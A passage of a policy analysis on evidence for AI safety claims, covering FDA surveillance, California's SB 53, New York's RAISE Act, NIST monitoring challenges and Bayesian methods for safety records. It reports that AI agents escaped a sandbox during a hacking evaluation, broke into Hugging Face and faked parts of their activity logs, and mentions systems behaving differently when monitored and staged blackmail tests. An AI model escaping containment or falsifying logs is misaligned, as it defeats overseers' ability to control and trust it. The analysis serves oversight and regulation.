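After release, the FDA relies heavily on reports of harm. It warns against calculating rates of harm from its public database, because many events go unreported and the reports don't show how often people use each device. A report also depends on somebody noticing the failure. A nurse will notice a false sepsis alert, but may not notice when an alert should have come and didn't. For some devices, the FDA can order the manufacturer to run a surveillance study, which can count patients as well as injuries.

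Software changes more often than most devices do, so in 2022 Congress let manufacturers seek approval for future changes in advance. The manufacturer describes each planned change, the tests that the new version must pass, and the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application. A company could use this route to retrain a sepsis model on newer data. The plan requires evidence for each new version, but most of that evidence again comes from tests done before release.

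In September 2025 the FDA also invited comments on how to measure a device's performance in use, including which measures to track, what should trigger a closer check, and how clinicians' use of the device affects the results. The request was not a proposed rule. In December 2025 the agency said it would accept some real-world evidence without identifiable data on every patient, which removes one obstacle to using hospital records.

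### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer chooses its own thresholds, and the state sets no passing score.

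In California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The reporting form requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Large developers also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

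Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will see little beyond the anonymised, aggregated information in a yearly report that the office will produce from 2027. The law doesn't require that report to state how much people used the models, so a rise in incidents won't show whether the rate of harm has gone up.

Enforcement is another weakness. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and says private parties can't sue over noncompliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the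 state assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) describe a law that requires safety protocols, testing and audits, and creates a state agency to monitor incidents. They object that the law選ects models by the money and computing power spent on training, although the risk from an agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. Illinois also has a law similar to California's, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

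### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the rules

California did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10, 2026, that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, either after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or after a developer loses control of a model. Neither covers the Hugging Face incident, because nobody was hurt. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An unsupervised cyberattack can qualify, but no published account of the Hugging Face incident suggests damage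 on that scale.

The last kind of incident requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the breach as excluded because it happened during a safety evaluation. The exclusion in the law's text is narrower, applying only to this kind of incident and only to tests designed to elicit such deception, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking. OpenAI arguably should have reported the breach, since the agents also faked parts of their activity logs. But that deception would still have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and state officials took the view that the incident did not qualify.

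A mandatory report might not have achieved much at that point. OpenAI announced its role two days after the alert that led it to the agents, within the 15-day limit, and a report to the state would have been confidential. An earlier report could have mattered more. OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. If SB 53 had covered near misses, a 15-day deadline would have fallen in the first half of June, about a month before the attack. The report would have warned officials, although SB 53 gives them no power to stop a test.

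GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe. But EU rules did not require an independent external investigation, or require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. The outside investigators therefore worked on terms they had agreed with OpenAI. These limited the investigation to events in the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning signs in May.

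### What NIST found about monitoring methods

Rules that require monitoring also need a method for doing it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as report AI 800-4, examines the available methods. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 people from NIST's AI consortium. (The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and papers into six kinds of monitoring.

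| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers for comparison may come late, cost too much or not exist |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Different parts of the infrastructure keep separate logs |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and the quality of its output | People tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy |
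| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse the system | A system may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | The rules vary from place to place and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | A harm spread across thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and often didn't know what to measure or what to do when they found an anomaly. Each incident database uses its own criteria. Without agreed methods, two companies' monitoring plans could both satisfy Article 72 and still produce results that a regulator can't compare.

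Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the papers, and covered the widest range of problems. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have underexplored the subject. The inference is tentative, because NIST invited the participants in the two smaller workshops and found many of the papers by following citations from a few starting points, and a different selection might have given different shares. Still, the field trials with clinicians suggest that the gap in research is real, since a log of an assistant's output can't show whether a doctor has stopped looking carefully.

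NIST's *New Report* describes its main contribution as identifying and organising the problems and recording what experts think about them. It sets no standard, though it can be mistaken for one because NIST published it. Its literature review covered only papers released by June 2025, so it couldn't draw on the agent incidents of 2026.

### The case for stronger duties

Supporters of stronger duties argue that governments can't write good rules without better evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to produce that evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose what supports it, and public bodies check the claims. The approach works only if the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and the report lists this among the things California needs to strengthen.

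GovAI wants reporting rules to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Under such rules, the Hugging Face breach would have qualified without proof of injury. Near misses also give regulators more data. If an agent attempts 100 unauthorised payments for every one that goes through, a regulator that knows how much people used the agent will detect a change in attempts long before it can detect a change in losses.

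GovAI also recommends rules on what data developers must preserve and better ways to trace an action to the agent responsible. Investigators need both, because a victim's logs may record an attack but not whose agent carried it out. For sufficiently serious cases, GovAI wants independent investigations, followed by a plan to fix the failure and a check that the developer has carried it out. There is some support for this last step from other industries. Stein and Dunlop (2024) write in *Safe beyond sale* that incident reporting in healthcare works best alongside standard corrective actions. They also write that accident investigation boards sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, so a reporting duty by itself may do little.

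Even with better incident reports, regulators can't calculate an incident rate without data on how much a system is used. Stein and Dunlop want regulators to receive data on which businesses use a model and how people use it, as well as on harm. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position*, argue that governments should connect these sources, because separate records of use and harm can't show whether one led to the other. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives a continuous supply of anonymised payment data from credit card providers, and a regulator could receive session counts from AI developers in the same way.

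However, developers may not be able to supply all the data. Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the company can't see those sessions or any incidents that occur in them. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend to the businesses that build and run products with such models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If only the largest developers had to report, an incident like that would be missed.

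### Cost, privacy, secrecy and too many reports

The state's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If a developer ran 50,000 agent sessions a month in tests and an agent did something unauthorised in 1% of them, a duty to report every near miss would produce 500 reports a month from that company alone, and officials might overlook an important one. The federal regulator for driverless cars has already raised its reporting threshold.

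A better rule would require individual reports only for serious incidents and near misses. For other incidents, the developer would send a monthly count together with the number of sessions. Both the developer and the state would have less work, and the state could calculate incident rates.

Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing transcripts than to sharing counts. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that even the times and details in an incident report could help someone identify a user. Stein and Dunlop add that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. They mention, as an option, monitoring usage only by businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. But the total number of sessions in a month identifies nobody, so a developer can't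 reasonably withhold it on privacy grounds.

Trade secrecy is a more plausible reason, because usage figures show competitors how a product is doing. SB 53 lets developers redact secrets from published documents if they describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. Regulators could similarly receive usage figures in confidence and publish only rates. Outsiders would have to trust the regulator's calculation, but that would still be better than having no rate.

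Cost is the hardest of the four objections to assess, because nobody in these debates gives a reliable estimate. The workshop participants named computing, staff and the human review of outputs as significant expenses. One also complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from full ethical review. These costs and delays would affect small firms most, which is a reason to make the duties depend on risk. Company size is a poor measure of risk, because a small firm's agent can also empty a bank account.

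Companies have a reason not to look for failures, because reporting one may invite a lawsuit, and more detailed rules could make this problem worse. In November 2026, for example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, including some attacks that the company had disclosed itself. Matias and Zhang think that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and want the state to make reporting cheaper. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would give developers some legal protection if they report early and candidly. The protection would need limits, or a negligent developer could escape responsibility by admitting its failures.

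### California's proposed changes

OpenAI opposed California's first attempt at an AI safety law but now wants the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (quoted in CalMatters).

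Under the recommendations released on November 18, California would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also order a developer to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

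The state would license the auditors and might choose which auditor examines which company. This addresses a conflict of interest. A member of METR's staff told a state senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they can keep working with them. Newsom has already signed two laws that prepare for such a system. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

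The November recommendations are not law, and legislators cannot propose bills based on them until they return on December 7, 2026. None of the recommendations that CalMatters lists would require developers to report how much people use their systems. The closest one would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their own research.

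## Comparing the cases and combining tests with field data

A regulator that received every test result and session count would still have to decide how much weight to give each. The cases so far differ widely in what evidence exists and what it left out.

| Case and claim | Test evidence | Field evidence | Exposure known? | Missed by the tests | Missed by the field data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
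| Chat models refuse harmful requests | Fixed prompt lists such as AdvBench | Almost none linked to test scores | No | Rare failures, and requests not on the list | Whether better scores mean less harm |
| Office agents don't blackmail anyone | One staged scenario, 100 runs per model | No known real case in 2025 | No | Small deceptions in routine work | Situations that have not arisen yet |
| AI agents stay within their instructions | Hacking tests in sandboxes | Incident reports, some usage logs | Only to developers | Accidents such as deleted photos | Harm that nobody noticed or reported |
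| Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers | Simulation and track tests | Crash reports over 271.3 million miles | Yes | Cars passing stopped school buses | Whether deaths are rarer, and how the cars do on freeways |
| Sepsis alerts help patients | Accuracy on hospital records | Alert logs and patient outcomes | Yes, in each study | Whether staff respond | How many patients would have died without the alert |
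| Clinicians do better with AI | Exams and written cases | Randomised trials | Yes, in each trial | Correct answers that people don't use | Rare harms and slow loss of skill |
| Chatbots don't harm regular users | Offline tests and a short A/B test | Trials of three to four weeks, longer surveys | Only to providers | Flattery | Effects of the chatbot after the first month |

Waymo's injury record is the strongest field evidence in the table. Injury crashes are common enough to count (about 180 so far) and hard to overlook, and no operator's reaction affects whether the car crashes. The record's main weakness is that the company pools data from different versions of the system over six years. The other cases differ from Waymo's in how rare the harm is, how visible it is, how much operators affect it, or how fast the system changes.

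Field data can measure a harm only if it happens often enough to count. The miles driven are enough to answer the question about injuries but not the one about deaths, which are rarer. Blackmail by an office agent may be so rare that it would not appear in any log until someone had already been harmed.

An unnoticed harm is worse than a missing data point, because the evaluator counts the task as safe. Evaluators can see flattery in a single reply, but not a user's growing loneliness. Following up with people can make some harms easier to detect, although many may not answer, as Penda's clinics found.

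When operators act on a system's output, testing the system alone doesn't measure whether it is safe in use. Clinicians responded to most TREWS alerts, while staff at another health system left most alerts from Epic's model unacknowledged. Two equally accurate alerts could therefore have very different effects on patients.

When an AI system changes quickly, researchers have too little time to study any one version. The MASAI researchers published their interval-cancer results about three years after the last woman joined the trial. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a major update about every ten weeks in its first year, and at that pace a three-year study would have covered about 15 versions.

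General-purpose agents do badly on all four counts. Their worst harms are rare, many of their mistakes are hard to see, their users approve nearly everything, and developers keep adding tools. Field evidence is more necessary for them than for most systems, but outsiders have very little of it.

### Dividing the work

The pharmacy chain from the first section claims that its assistant leads customers to take a harmful dose in at most one in 100,000 conversations. No single study could support that claim, but the chain can divide the work among several studies.

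Before release, worst-case tests should cover harms too severe to learn about from customers, such as help with an overdose, and hazards the chain already knows about, such as questions about two medicines at once. A limited release can then measure common errors on real questions. If a pharmacist checks every answer before the customer sees it, most errors will be caught as near misses, which the chain can count without anyone taking a wrong dose.

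Once pharmacists check only some of the answers, the chain needs a longitudinal study of both the pharmacists and the customers. It would show whether the checks are getting worse and whether regular users are being harmed gradually.

Testers should also turn every incident into tests for the next version, varying the medicine, the customer's age and the wording. If they test only the original conversation, the developer may fix that conversation and leave the fault in place.

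### Conservative Bayesian inference

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian inference uses what the chain knew before release. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible harm rate, and updates it with the record of use. But few people can justify a complete prior, and when the record contains no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's shape.

Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop and other researchers at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference to get around this. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to driverless cars. The assessor states one main belief: with confidence $\theta$, the harm rate is no higher than an ambitious target $\epsilon$. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. After $n$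 tasks without harm, the assessor's confidence that the harm rate is at most $p$ should be at least

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}, \qquad p > \epsilon.$$

This is the worst case because a safe system barely meets the target and an unsafe one barely exceeds the claimed rate, so a clean record distinguishes them as poorly as possible.

Suppose the claim is that driverless cars have no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, and the target is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the cars meet the target needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident in the claim. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The classical calculation gives 275 million regardless of the assessor's initial confidence.

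For the pharmacy's claim of one in 100,000, with a target of one in 10 million, the formula gives these figures.

| Confidence before release that the assistant meets the target | Conversations without harm needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 80% | 157,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |

The rule of three requires about 300,000, roughly the number the formula gives for someone who thinks the assistant has a 50% chance of meeting the target.

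Starting with 90% confidence saves the chain three quarters of the work, so the chain has an obvious motive to claim that much confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the figure on how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. They also point to simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The chain could add a small program that blocks any dose above the official maximum. It could not justify 90% confidence with 2,000 correct answers to dosing questions, because they provide almost no evidence about a rate of one in 10 million.

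The formula also assumes that every task carries the same small chance of harm, that tasks don't affect one another, and that somebody notices every harm. No clean record, however long, can support a claim stricter than the target.

By Zhao and colleagues' method, a single death would raise the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million in the classical calculation. This is because the worst case changes after a death. A car that meets the target may be so safe that it would almost never have a fatal accident, so an accident is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

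A record can also lack necessary detail. A program that decides when a car should brake can brake without reason or fail to brake when it should. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that if a log counts failures without recording their type, even an assessor who is trying to be cautious may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The pharmacy should likewise log needless referrals to the pharmacist separately from missed overdoses.

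### How much risk remains at the start

Early in a release, the chance that the safety claim is wrong matters more than the rate it states. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, put an upper limit on the chance of an accident in the next task:

$$p_L q_L + (1-p_L)\,q_H,$$

where $q_L$ is the claimed rate, $p_L$ is the confidence in it, and $q_H$ is the worst plausible rate if the claim is wrong. An assessor who is 99% confident in a rate of one in a billion, and thinks it could otherwise be as high as one in 1,000, gets a limit of about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times worse than the claim. Demonstrating an even lower $q_L$ with the same confidence would make almost no difference.

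In a set of slides, Strigini (2025) recommends backup claims, which apply if the main claim is wrong. In his example, an assessor is 90% confident that the probability of failure is at most one in 10 million, but can claim only one in 100 if that is wrong. Overall, the assessor should believe a limit of about one in 1,000. If separate evidence supports a backup claim of one in 10,000, the limit drops to about one in 100,000. Worst-case tests may therefore be more useful for supporting a modest backup claim than for making the main claim stricter.

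### Likelihood ratios about different hypotheses

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of all the tests a model has passed can overstate the evidence that it is safe. In Kaur's examples, a clean AdvBench run cut the odds that a model was unsafe to about 7% of their starting value, and a red-team campaign that found nothing cut them to one ninth. Multiplying the two suggests a reduction of more than 100-fold.

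But "unsafe" meant something different in each example. For AdvBench it meant failing on one request in 100, and for the campaign it meant that skilled attackers would usually succeed. A model can refuse every plain request and still fail against a skilled attacker, so the product is not the odds of either hypothesis.

To combine the results, an assessor must choose one hypothesis, such as "this version leads to a harmful dose in more than one of every 100,000 conversations", and estimate how likely each result would be if it were true and if it were false. A clean AdvBench run would be about equally likely either way, so the ratio of the two probabilities would be close to 1. The results must also be independent given the hypothesis, but two benchmarks that share many prompts partly provide the same evidence.

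### When evidence expires

All this evidence applies to one version of a system in one set of conditions. A new model, tool, group of users or setting can make it out of date, because results depend on the whole system and not on the model alone, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out. The pharmacy's evidence could also become out of date with no change to the software, if pharmacists stopped checking answers carefully.

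A system that learns during use would be harder still to evaluate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that adjusts itself to keep users satisfied. Most users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually refuses less, and after six months the evaluators' report no longer describes the model in use. The piece proposes limits on how far a model may change before somebody tests it again, and an expiry date for each evaluation. It also notes that, as of January 2026, the most capable models did not yet learn this way on a large scale.

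In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much of a system's operating record to keep after its context changes, rather than keeping all or none of it, as developers often do. In their example, a car has driven through the winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the researchers assume 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

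Zhao and colleagues get similarly strict results for a new version of a car. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the new version needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the old version needed from scratch because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the target, but has only the weaker assurance that the new one is probably no worse.

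A safety record can also become much less informative when a system moves to a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, estimates that Waymo's cars had 2.9 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10.15 in Austin. (The Austin figure is probably too high, because Jang allocated recent miles to each city according to its share of all miles so far, and Austin's share was growing.) Predicting one city's rate from the combined rate of the others worked badly. For Miami, a model that accounted for similarities between cities gave a 95% interval of 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, which extends from far below Phoenix's estimated rate to above Austin's.

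### A worked example

The pharmacy chain wants 95% confidence in its claim of at most one harmful dose in 100,000 conversations, without relying on prior confidence. By the rule of three, it needs about 300,000 conversations without a harmful dose. If it learns of only half the harmful doses, it needs 600,000 conversations without a reported one.

Suppose the chain reaches 600,000 conversations, and then an update changes the database entries for medicines that come up in half of them. The record for the other medicines is still valid, so the chain keeps half of its evidence and needs 300,000 more conversations.

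Those 300,000 conversations must all be about the changed medicines. Only half of ordinary conversations would be, so the chain would have to wait for 600,000 new ones. If it stopped after 300,000 ordinary conversations, only 150,000 would be about the changed medicines, and the overall harm rate could still be as high as one in 50,000.

Frequent updates limit what the chain can ever claim. If customers have $m$ conversations between updates, and each update leaves a share $v$ of the record valid, the usable record can never exceed

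$$\frac{m}{1-v}.$$

With 100,000 conversations a month and a monthly update that halves the value of the earlier record, the record is never worth more than 200,000 conversations. If the chain learns of half the harms, this supports a claim of one in 33,000 at best, however many years of data it collects. To support a stronger claim, the chain would have to update less often or show that its updates leave more of the system unchanged.

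The chain can't realistically show that its assistant causes no more than one harm per billion conversations. It would need 3 billion conversations without harm, or 6 billion if it detects only half of harms. At a million conversations a day, 6 billion would take more than 16 years, and the chain would have replaced the assistant many times by then.

Other industries have had to deal with this problem. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, but ask for proof that developers followed demanding practices rather than statistical proof that the software meets this limit. A nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so no single layer has to be that reliable. If three layers each fail once in 1,000 times,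 independently of one another, all three fail together once in a billion. Independence is difficult to achieve, however. For example, a pharmacist who has learned to trust the assistant is not an independent layer.

### Exposing people to harm

The most serious objection to field evidence is that collecting it uses customers as test subjects. Tests before release can reduce the risk to them but can't remove it, so the chain should limit how many customers face it.

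Suppose the assistant is much worse than the tests suggested and leads to a harmful dose once in 1,000 conversations. If the chain released it everywhere at once, the assistant would harm about 300 people in the first 300,000 conversations. A first stage of 3,000 conversations would harm about three people and has a 95% chance of harming at least one, which should be enough to stop the release. If the chain notices only half of harms, the chance of noticing at least one falls to 78%. So it should follow up with every customer in the first stage, when there are still few enough to call.

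Bishop and colleagues (2022) calculate how quickly a release can grow. If an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no dangerous design fault, then after any amount of use without an accident, the assessor can be about 94% confident that the next five times as much use will also be accident-free. A growing fleet accumulates that further use sooner. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, it takes only about 1.45 times as long as the fleet has already been running.

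In one of their examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten more each month. The period for which the company has 95% confidence of no accident falls to 10 months. If it adds three a month for the first year instead, the period never falls below about 15 months.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes the same argument about aircraft. It proposes that certification should require confidence only in a small fleet's first six months of operation. The record from those months would then support confidence in the next six months of a larger fleet.

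The assumption that a system has no dangerous faults is reasonable for a driverless metro train, but hardly for a language model. Bishop and colleagues accept that it doesn't fit cars on public roads either, and use it only as an approximation during a short early period. The chain could do the same for its first few thousand conversations, but not for a national release.

### Stopping rules

The chain should decide before the release what would stop it. Otherwise it might respond to a harmful dose by calling it bad luck, restarting the count and waiting for 300,000 clean conversations in a row. An assistant that causes harm once in 100,000 conversations has a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 without harm. If the chain keeps restarting the count, it will take about 1.9 million conversations on average to get a clean run, and the assistant will harm about 19 people in that time. So every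 harm has to count unless the chain fixes the cause, which creates a new version to which most of the old record may no longer apply.

Stopping a study as soon as the results look good causes a similar error. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) describes a simulation based on poker games in which there was no real effect. Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every hand and stopping at the first favourable result produced a false finding in 61% of 2,000 attempts.

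Some statistical methods stay valid however often people check the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. The chain could bet against the hypothesis that its assistant meets the claim, update the winnings after each conversation, and stop the release if the winnings passed a limit set in advance. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that nobody had yet applied such methods to judging whether the evidence for governing an AI system is sufficient.

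An alarm is useful only if people know what to do about it. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real forecasting data through detectors of this kind, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold. The damage in that study came from the automatic response to alarms. The chain's plan should name who investigates an alarm, how quickly, and whether the assistant stays on in the meantime. The chain should switch the assistant off at once for a possible overdose, but can leave it on for a rise in complaints about tone.

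### Delay, cost and control of the data

Field evidence also arrives late. Some delay is unavoidable, but a company can limit its claims to the period it has studied. It can also keep a randomly chosen group of sites on the old version for a while, so that it can still compare the two versions when slow outcomes appear. When a company can't undo the harm, field evidence comes too late to protect the first people harmed, so the decision to deploy has to rest on tests and on limits to what the system can do.

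The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Supporting a claim of at most one harm in 1,000 tasks takes about 3,000 tasks without harm, a hundredth of what the chain needs. A company that can't gather enough evidence for a strong claim can make a weaker one or give the system less authority. If a pharmacist approves every answer, for example, the chain needs less evidence about the assistant and more about the pharmacist. A tool that drafts meeting notes may need only a log of corrections and an easy way to complain, while one that changes patients' treatment should have a randomised introduction.

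The objection about interested parties is harder to answer, because the company that profits from the system usually holds the data. Publishing more figures won't help much if the company chooses which figures to publish, so outsiders need its session counts and a random sample of sessions.

Random samples are too small to measure rare harms directly, but they can show how much the company's own monitoring misses. Suppose evaluators read 5,000 ordinary conversations and find 20 wrong doses, eight of which the chain's system had flagged. Its detection rate for wrong doses is then about 40%, though with only 20 cases it could be from about 19% to 64%. For harms too rare to appear in a sample, evaluators can plant errors in a copy of the system, as in red-teaming, and count how many the monitoring catches. They can then estimate a harm rate from the company's reports and session counts without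 relying on the company's claims about how much it detects.
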